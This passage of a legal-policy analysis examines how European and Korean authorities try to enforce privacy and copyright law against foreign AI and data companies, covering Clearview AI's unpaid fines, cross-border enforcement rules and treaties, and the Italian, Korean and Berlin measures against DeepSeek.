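| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for not complying | None |
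| Austria | May 2023 | No fine | Erase one person's data; appoint an EU representative | Not applicable |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay over €5 million more | None |

The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. Many press reports give a figure of about €100 million, which seems to include the further Dutch penalties. The second French fine followed automatically from the first decision, which set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. The French regulator charged Clearview for 52 days. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI* records that Clearview had supplied no evidence of compliance. Austria's order was much narrower than the others and covered only the person who had complained, as the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) explains.

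Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had not paid any of the fines. Six months later the privacy group noyb said the company was still ignoring the authorities, and no later report mentions a payment. Britain differs because Clearview has appealed its fine there and does not have to pay while the appeal continues.

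Clearview also does not appear to have deleted Europeans' data. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that the company cannot tell from a photograph whether somebody lives in France. This makes it hard to comply with an order covering a whole population, but not with a request from a person who sends in her own picture. Solomon points out that Clearview told the Hamburg authority in a separate case that it had deleted certain data.

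The Greek and Italian authorities had trouble even delivering their decisions to Clearview. Greece sent its notice through the foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, the city where Clearview lists its address. A consular document of September 2024, more than two years after the decision, records that nobody came to collect it. Italy also tried its consulate and got no reply, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm.

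The Greek authority told Solomon it could not start collecting the fine, because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. One Greek official said the authority had never expected payment and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

### Pursuing the directors

The Dutch authority has looked into holding Clearview's managers personally liable. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, speaking about fines, said that directors are liable if they know that the company is violating the GDPR, have the power to stop it and consciously let it continue. Dutch administrative law allows an authority to fine the people who directed a company's offence, but a fine on an American manager is as hard to collect as one on the company, unless the manager has property in Europe.

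A criminal case could put more pressure on individuals. On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some violations crimes. The PPC Land headline *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* overstates this step, because a complaint is only a request that prosecutors investigate. No charge against a Clearview manager had been reported by early December 2026.

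Section 63 punishes anyone who uses personal data that they obtained unlawfully or through their job, if they intend to enrich themselves unlawfully or harm another person. The complaint faces a legal obstacle because the person concerned must also have a legitimate interest in keeping the data secret. Clearview would argue that nobody has such an interest in a photograph on a public web page. Prosecutors could answer that the secret is the numerical code that Clearview calculates from the face, which the person never published.

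The maximum sentence is one year, which is enough for a European arrest warrant that police across the EU can execute. Extradition from the United States is much less likely, because its treaty with Austria requires an offence punishable by more than a year in both countries. A Clearview manager would therefore mainly risk arrest when travelling, like the French officer in the *Lotus* case. A conviction could make it difficult for him to do business in Europe, but it would not delete any photographs.

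### Why fines stop at the border

Courts have long refused to collect money for foreign governments. In *The Antelope* (1825), a case about captured slaves, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". English judges had already taken a similar view of foreign taxes. These principles are called the penal and revenue rules.

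In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court held that a law is penal if it punishes an offence against the public, but not if it gives a remedy to the injured person. The case concerned a New York law that made directors who signed false statements about their company's capital personally liable for its debts. A creditor who won a judgment under this law could enforce it in Maryland because the law gave him a remedy. A GDPR fine, which goes to the state, is penal under this test.

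American state laws on foreign judgments follow the same principle. Most states have adopted a version of a uniform act drafted in 1962 and revised in 2005. New York, where Clearview has its address, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both have the later version. The act covers foreign court judgments for a sum of money but excludes taxes and any "fine or other penalty". Most GDPR fines also fall outside it because a regulator, not a court, issued them. The act lets judges recognise other foreign judgments out of comity, but a European authority that relied on this would be asking a judge to depart from *The Antelope*.

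There is a good argument for the rule. Russian courts have fined Google for failing to remove material about the war in Ukraine, and few people in California would want their courts to collect that money. A judge who enforced French privacy fines but not Russian censorship fines would have to assess foreign governments' policies case by case. Governments can make those judgments better by treaty. Many already collect one another's taxes this way, so the penal and revenue rules can be overcome.

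The EU and the United States have no such treaty for privacy fines and do not appear to have begun negotiating one. According to Solomon, a 2021 study for the EDPB warned that many countries would not enforce GDPR fines, and it proposed that regulators make agreements with each other and that serious violations be treated like cross-border crimes.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is the main recent attempt to make court judgments enforceable across borders. It took effect between the EU and Ukraine in 2023 and for Britain in July 2025. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not joined.

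The convention would hardly help in these cases even if every country joined. Article 1 limits it to civil and commercial matters and excludes revenue, customs and administrative matters, which rules out regulators' fines. Article 2 also excludes subjects including privacy and intellectual property, so the convention does not cover a reader's claim that a developer misused her comments or the newspaper's claim that the developer copied its articles.

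A claim for breach of contract has a better chance. Article 2 also says that the convention still covers a judgment if an excluded subject came up only as a preliminary question. If the newspaper sues its media-analysis partner for breaking a promise not to resell the archive, it can argue that the case is about the promise, even if the judge had to consider who owned the copyright. The partner would argue that the case is really about intellectual property.

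The newspaper could also use an older treaty, the 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements. If a contract gives the courts of one member country exclusive jurisdiction, courts in the other members must generally enforce the resulting judgment. The members include the EU, Britain and Singapore, and the treaty does not exclude privacy or copyright. A French newspaper that supplied data to a company in Singapore could therefore include a clause giving the French courts exclusive jurisdiction, then seek to enforce their judgment in Singapore. The treaty does not cover agreements with consumers, and it does not help against a developer that never signed a contract.

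### Damages awards and the order against Suno

Damages are easier to enforce abroad than fines because they compensate a person. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for harm caused by a violation, and a final award would normally count as a money judgment under the American uniform act. The foreign court must also have had jurisdiction over the defendant by American standards. The act accepts jurisdiction if the defendant had an office in the foreign country and the claim arose from its business there, if the defendant had agreed to that court in advance, or if it appeared in the case and contested more than jurisdiction.

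A company that ignores a European lawsuit can therefore still argue at home that the European court lacked jurisdiction. Someone who sued Clearview in Athens and won by default would probably face this objection in New York. A reader whose newspaper had exported her comments under the EU's standard contractual clauses would be better off, because the recipient would have agreed in advance to the jurisdiction of European courts. In either case, American lawyers would cost far more than the compensation for one comment.

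Suno defended itself on the merits in Munich, so it will have difficulty claiming that the German court lacked jurisdiction over it. GEMA has no sum to enforce yet. If it obtains one, Suno can argue that an American court should refuse to enforce it because it conflicts with American public policy, particularly fair use.

A dispute over photographs of Picasso's works suggests how that argument would go. A French court ordered Alan Wofsy, an art publisher in San Francisco, to pay the owner of the rights to the photographs, Yves Sicre de Fontbrune, a €2 million *astreinte* for continuing to infringe them. French courts impose this kind of payment for disobeying an order. In 2016 the federal appeals court for California held that the award was not a fine or penalty, because it went to the owner and served much the same purpose as damages. In 2022 it rejected Wofsy's public policy defence, after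 finding that fair use would not have protected his copying. GEMA's chances of collecting for the training in America therefore depend partly on whether American judges accept fair use in the record companies' own case against Suno.

The injunctions are much harder to enforce in the United States. The uniform act covers only money, so GEMA would have to rely on comity to have an American court order Suno to stop training. The fines for disobedience go to the German state, not to GEMA, which makes them look penal under *Huntington*. GEMA can do more inside the EU. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Realchemie* (2011) that a German fine of this type, imposed to enforce a private party's rights, is a civil matter, so courts in other member states can enforce it. The fines could therefore be collected from any money Suno holds in a Dutch or Irish bank account.

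Suno could also go to an American court first. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then got a federal court in California to bar enforcement in the United States because the order conflicted with an American law protecting internet companies from liability for other people's content. Suno would need a different legal ground, probably fair use.

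### Representatives in the EU and Korea

Article 27 of the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that fall under the regulation because they serve or monitor people there. Such a company must appoint a representative in a member state, to whom authorities and individuals can write, unless its processing is occasional and low-risk. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, reports that Clearview had still not appointed one by mid-2026, three years after Austria ordered it to.

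A representative would have made it much easier to deliver the Greek and Italian decisions, but would probably not have paid the fines. Under Recital 80, the representative should be subject to enforcement proceedings if the company does not comply. But the EDPB reads the GDPR as making representatives liable only for their own duties, such as keeping records and answering an authority's questions. The English High Court took a similar view in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), when it struck out a businessman's claim against the British representative of an American company that had published a profile of him. If the law made representatives pay, few firms would offer the service to a company like Clearview.

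The duty is also hard to enforce against those who ignore it. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and phone numbers, €525,000 for having no representative. The authority could not establish where the site was based, so this fine was as hard to collect as any other.

South Korea has similar rules for larger foreign companies, and its experience suggests that formally appointing a domestic agent is not enough. In September 2026 the PIPC told five companies to improve how they handle privacy enquiries, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). The domestic agents of OpenAI and Nike were not handling complaints properly, and DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese.

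The AI Act goes a little further for developers of general-purpose models. A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before putting a model on the market. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The representative must also resign, and tell the Office why, if it believes the developer is breaking the Act. Most open-weight models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

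### Money within reach

An authority can usually ask a court to seize the bank balances that a foreign company holds in the authority's country, and the debts that local customers owe it. If a French deployer pays licence fees to a developer in B, a French court could order the deployer to pay those fees to the state until the fine is settled. This doesn't require any help from B. Clearview has no such income in the EU, but a developer with thousands of European business customers does.

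Even then, payment can take years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and the companies generally appeal. But Google and Meta have subsidiaries, staff and bank accounts in Dublin, so they will have to pay if they lose their appeals.

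Clearview had little cash to pay claims even in the United States, where courts had full power over it. Biometric Update reports that the company offered people suing under an Illinois biometric data law a 23% stake because it could not afford a cash settlement. Even if a European authority persuaded a New York court to collect its fine, those plaintiffs might already have a claim on much of what Clearview is worth.

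## Blocking and withdrawing models in the home market

A state that cannot collect a fine from a developer abroad can still act on the service the developer offers at home. It can forbid the service, or put pressure on the companies that bring it to users, such as app stores, cloud hosts and deployers. The main options are:

| Measure | Who uses it | Who has to act | Effect if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
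| Ban on processing local people's data | Data protection authority | Developer | The service closes to local users |
| Suspension of downloads | Authority, by agreement with the developer | Developer | The app gains no new users |
| Notice of illegal content | Anyone | App store or other host | The app or model disappears from that host |
| Order to stop offering a model | Court, as with Suno in Germany | Developer | The model leaves the national market |
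| Checks on deployers | Data protection authority | Local companies | Local products stop using the model |
| Ban on government use | Government | Public bodies and their suppliers | The developer loses public customers |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Developer | The model leaves the EU market |

The response to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of V3 and R1, is the best test of several of these measures. Its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and within six months authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany had each tried a different measure.

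### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that it had removed its app from the Italian stores. The Garante found that the app was gone, but the website still worked and people with existing accounts could log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied.

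On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, forbade DeepSeek to process the personal data of people in Italy in the context of its service (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*). The breaches listed in the order include a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of users' data in China and the lack of an EU representative. Disobeying the order is a crime under Italian law and can also lead to a GDPR fine.

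The Italian Data Protection Authority's order against DeepSeek binds only the company and does not require Italian internet providers to cut off the website. It therefore depends on DeepSeek to shut out Italian users, although the authority's press release, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025), calls it a block.

Read literally, the order could also cover the model. If R1's weights contain personal data about an Italian politician, DeepSeek processes that data every time it runs the model, even for a user in Brazil. To comply fully, DeepSeek would have to remove the data from the weights or close the service everywhere. The Garante probably did not intend this, since it gave reasons that concern the service's users and did not mention training.

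The Garante opened an investigation at the same time, but does not appear to have published a final decision as of early December 2026. In January 2026, Italy's competition regulator closed a separate case about DeepSeek's warnings that its chatbot can give false answers, after the company promised to improve the warnings.

### South Korea's suspension

The PIPC's recommendation achieved more than the Garante's order. The PIPC advised DeepSeek to suspend its app while fixing its privacy practices, and DeepSeek agreed. Korean app stores stopped offering the app at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The website stayed open, according to Benzinga, and people who already had the app could keep using it.

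The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or asking for their consent. The data included the full text of prompts, sent to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the app's interface. The PIPC replied that this did not require the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

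Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the PIPC's estimate that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users. It also reports that the app had about 50,000 daily users during its one month in the stores. Multiplying 50,000 users by 30 days gives 1.5 million, so the estimate may count someone who used the app every day as 30 users.

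The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for the transfers, immediately destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Such a recommendation is not binding at first, but if the company accepts it within ten days, it has the force of a corrective order and the company must report on its progress within 60 days. If DeepSeek had refused, the PIPC could have opened a formal investigation, according to *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025).

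DeepSeek's app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April with several changes (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). The privacy policy was now in Korean, with a section on Korean law. It named the four foreign recipients and stated that users could refuse the transfers. Users could also have their inputs deleted and opt out of training, an option DeepSeek had added in March. A PIPC official said only that the commission could not confirm the deletion of the prompts already sent to Volcano until it received the relevant documents.

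The public record does not show whether it ever did. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, during a government competition for examples of good administration. The app was still under supervision in September 2026, when NewsTomato reported the PIPC's advice about DeepSeek replying to Korean users in Chinese. The PIPC gave that advice as part of a check on companies whose privacy policies it had rated inadequate the year before.

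### Deleting prompts and deleting what the model learned

DeepSeek had trained on people's prompts and gave them no way to refuse until 17 March 2025. The PIPC asked it to delete the prompts sent to Volcano and any information about children, but did not ask it to delete any model. Three months earlier, the PIPC had ordered Alipay to destroy a model.

The difference probably comes from what each company did wrong. Alipay had built its whole model on data it should never have received. The PIPC criticised DeepSeek for not explaining that it trained on users' inputs and for not offering an opt-out. Many other AI companies also train on their users' inputs. An opt-out can fix the problem for future training but does not undo earlier training.

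DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, about five days after it launched the app in Korea, so neither version can have learned much, if anything, from Korean users' prompts. Later versions could have, including the updated V3 that DeepSeek released on 24 March, a week after introducing the opt-out. DeepSeek has not said which conversations it used to train that update.

None of these measures helps the newspaper's readers. DeepSeek may have collected their comments by crawling the web, even if they never used its chatbot. Deleting every prompt in Volcano's storage would not remove the crawled text or change the weights.

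### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection authority began by asking DeepSeek, on 6 May 2025, to voluntarily take its apps out of the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these.

On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced that it had reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Anyone can send such a notice to a company that hosts content. The company must consider it promptly and carefully, but does not have to agree. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* points out that authorities normally punish GDPR violations with fines, and that a block would be new.

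The request to block the app did not work. The app was still in the German stores in August, according to *Berlin pushes back* from Pulse-Z, a small outlet. Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered. The contents page of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*, covering the year to 31 December, still lists the block as "beantragt" (requested). No removal had been reported by early December 2026.

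The notice had a legal weakness. A host that ignores a notice can lose its protection from liability only if a careful company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. Google could reasonably say that the app was not obviously illegal, because whether China protects Germans' data well enough is a difficult question. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices turn Apple and Google into judges of complex GDPR disputes, and that an app might be illegal in one member state but acceptable in another. Google also has a conflict of interest, because its own chatbot, Gemini, competes with DeepSeek.

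Berlin could have reduced these problems by first issuing a formal ban on the transfers, which DeepSeek could have challenged in court. Once the ban was final, the app stores would not have had to judge for themselves whether the transfers were legal.

The European Commission has more power over app stores than a Berlin authority. It supervises the largest platforms directly under the DSA and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. On 2 December 2026 an EU ban took effect on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban carries fines of up to €35 million, and the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Stores can recognise a fake nude much more easily than an unlawful data transfer, so they have less excuse for keeping these apps.

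The TikTok case in the United States shows how quickly app stores and hosts act when they face the penalty themselves. A 2024 law set fines for them of up to $5,000 per American user if they kept distributing or hosting the app under Chinese ownership. TikTok went offline for about half a day in January 2025, and Apple and Google kept it out of their American stores until February, when the government assured them that it would not enforce the law.

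### Deployers and cloud hosts

Even a successful notice would have removed only DeepSeek's own app. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 through their cloud services within about ten days of its release. A French company can run the model on a server in Europe without sending prompts to China. That removes Berlin's objection, but anything R1 learned from the newspaper's readers is still in the weights.

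An authority can still put pressure on deployers, whom the EDPB expects to check whether a developer trained its model unlawfully. But a French bank that looked up DeepSeek would find Italy's order, Korea's findings and Berlin's notice, all of which concern its users' data. None concludes that DeepSeek trained its models unlawfully, so the bank could check in good faith and still use them. No authority is publicly known to have penalised a deployer for failing to check.

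An authority that wants to use this pressure should therefore investigate the training and publish its conclusion, even if it expects the developer to ignore it. Deployers in A could then hardly claim they did not know.

The legal position of cloud hosts is less clear. A host that rents out a computer and lets the customer load any model normally just follows the customer's instructions. If the host puts R1 in its own catalogue, however, it has chosen the model, and an authority has a better argument that the host should have checked it. No court appears to have decided this question.

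Websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, are hosts too, and the newspaper could send them a DSA notice itself. If it attached long passages of its articles that the model had reproduced, a host could judge the complaint more easily than one that depended on Chinese surveillance law. The Munich rulings would support the notice, since they treat weights that contain a work as a copy of it. The English ruling on Getty's photographs would help less, because that court found no stored copies.

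Governments can also refuse to buy products that use a model. Taiwan barred its ministries from using DeepSeek in early 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered its removal from most civilian federal systems. Mehrotra (2026), in *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies*, reports that the ban covers apps built on DeepSeek's AI, and that the Chinese government accused the US of stretching the idea of national security. A supplier to these agencies must therefore stop using the model even if it runs the weights on its own American servers. The bans are about security, but a country could apply the same condition to models trained on unlawfully collected data.

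### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model under the AI Act

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for milder steps, such as bringing a copyright policy into line with the Act or reducing a serious systemic risk. Its AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer. A developer that ignores the request risks the same maximum fine as one that has no copyright policy.

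The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means stopping its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from deployers or disabling it. By analogy, a developer withdrawing a model would stop supplying the weights, and a developer recalling one would also have to make existing deployers stop using it. Nobody has yet tested how a developer would do that.

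The Article 93 power is useful to the newspaper only indirectly. The Commission could use it against a developer that refuses to adopt a copyright policy or publish a training-data summary, but a breach of the GDPR is not in itself a ground for using it. V3 and R1 are also protected for now, because developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

National authorities have a separate power to make a company correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an authority could argue that a recruitment tool that reveals people's private details should be taken off the market, whatever model it uses. This would be a new use of the power, and the company could keep the tool on sale by adding a good filter.

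The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any general-purpose model as of early December 2026. It had then held its enforcement powers for four months, and the AI Office was still collecting information.

### Weights that are already public

None of these measures can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and resell it. If DeepSeek deleted its files, other people could upload their copies. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's answers, and these would remain in use too.

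An authority can still act against a company in A that runs the weights for customers, and it can ask large hosts to remove them. These steps might keep the model out of most commercial products. They would not affect a hobbyist with a copy on a home computer, though a hobbyist reaches far fewer people than a popular chatbot.

Blocking the official service could make matters worse for someone whose data are in the model's weights. If a block drives users from DeepSeek's own chatbot to copies that run without its filters, an address that DeepSeek had suppressed at a person's request may appear in answers again.

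### Getting round a national block

Users can also avoid a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. In 2023, Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italian use of tools for bypassing blocks rose.

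Programmers are unusually good at getting around blocks, so the recovery probably overstates how easily everyone else coped. A block can also be effective without stopping everybody, because a developer that wants Italian subscribers or business customers loses most of them if they have to hide where they are.

### Leaving the market

A developer can respond by leaving the market or not entering it. DeepSeek, for example, told the Garante that it had removed its app and had no plans for Italy. If the developer really leaves, it stops offering services to people in the EU, and the GDPR loses its strongest link to the company from then on. The authority loses its influence over a company that still has the readers' comments in its dataset and weights and can keep serving the rest of the world.

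Companies have kept AI products out of the EU for several reasons, and data protection is only one of them:

- **Google** launched its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU. It arrived there in July, after discussions with the Irish regulator and some added privacy controls.
- **Meta** paused its plan to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, and held back its AI assistant. It launched a limited version in March 2025 and said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. It also excluded the EU from its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, as described earlier.
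- **Apple** announced in June 2026 that its new Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU at first. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, while Brussels called the delay Apple's own choice, according to Galluccio (2026), in *Siri AI in ritardo in Europa*.

The Meta case is the most useful to an enforcer. The regulator intervened before training, so there was nothing to remove from the weights, and Meta wanted the European market enough to wait. But the pause was temporary, and Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, with an opt-out.

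A model can reach the EU market even if its developer has clearly excluded the EU. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, another company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. That company takes on the duties the developer avoided, including the copyright policy and the training-data summary, although it may know very little about how the model was trained.

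### Is a block worth the harm?

Blocking a chatbot harms users who have done nothing wrong. The Italian programmers lost some work for a few days, and people who cannot afford an American subscription may lose their best free assistant. Blocking also reduces competition. DeepSeek's models are cheap and open, and shutting them out of Europe would mainly benefit larger companies that have also trained on scraped data. A regulator that blocks only the developers it cannot fine would treat similar conduct differently depending on the developer's nationality.

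Blocking or withdrawing a model may be the only measure that influences a distant company. Clearview has ignored tens of millions of euros in fines. But OpenAI added clearer privacy notices and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training so that ChatGPT could return to Italy. DeepSeek changed its policy and its app while new downloads were suspended in Korea for two months, but did not act on a request from Berlin. These cases are not directly comparable, since DeepSeek had agreed to the Korean suspension and may have cared more about that market.

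The reply is stronger when the violation is in the service itself, such as sending prompts to China. A developer can correct that within weeks, and the authority can then lift the block. If the violation is in the training, the only complete correction may be an expensive new model, so the block could last for years while the data stay in the weights and the model keeps running elsewhere. In that case, an authority would do better to start with narrower measures, such as requiring effective filters for local users, and block the model fully only if the developer refuses them. The threat of a block may be enough when a closed model has many paying customers in A, but blocking an open-weight model from a company with no interest in A mostly affects the people who use the official app.
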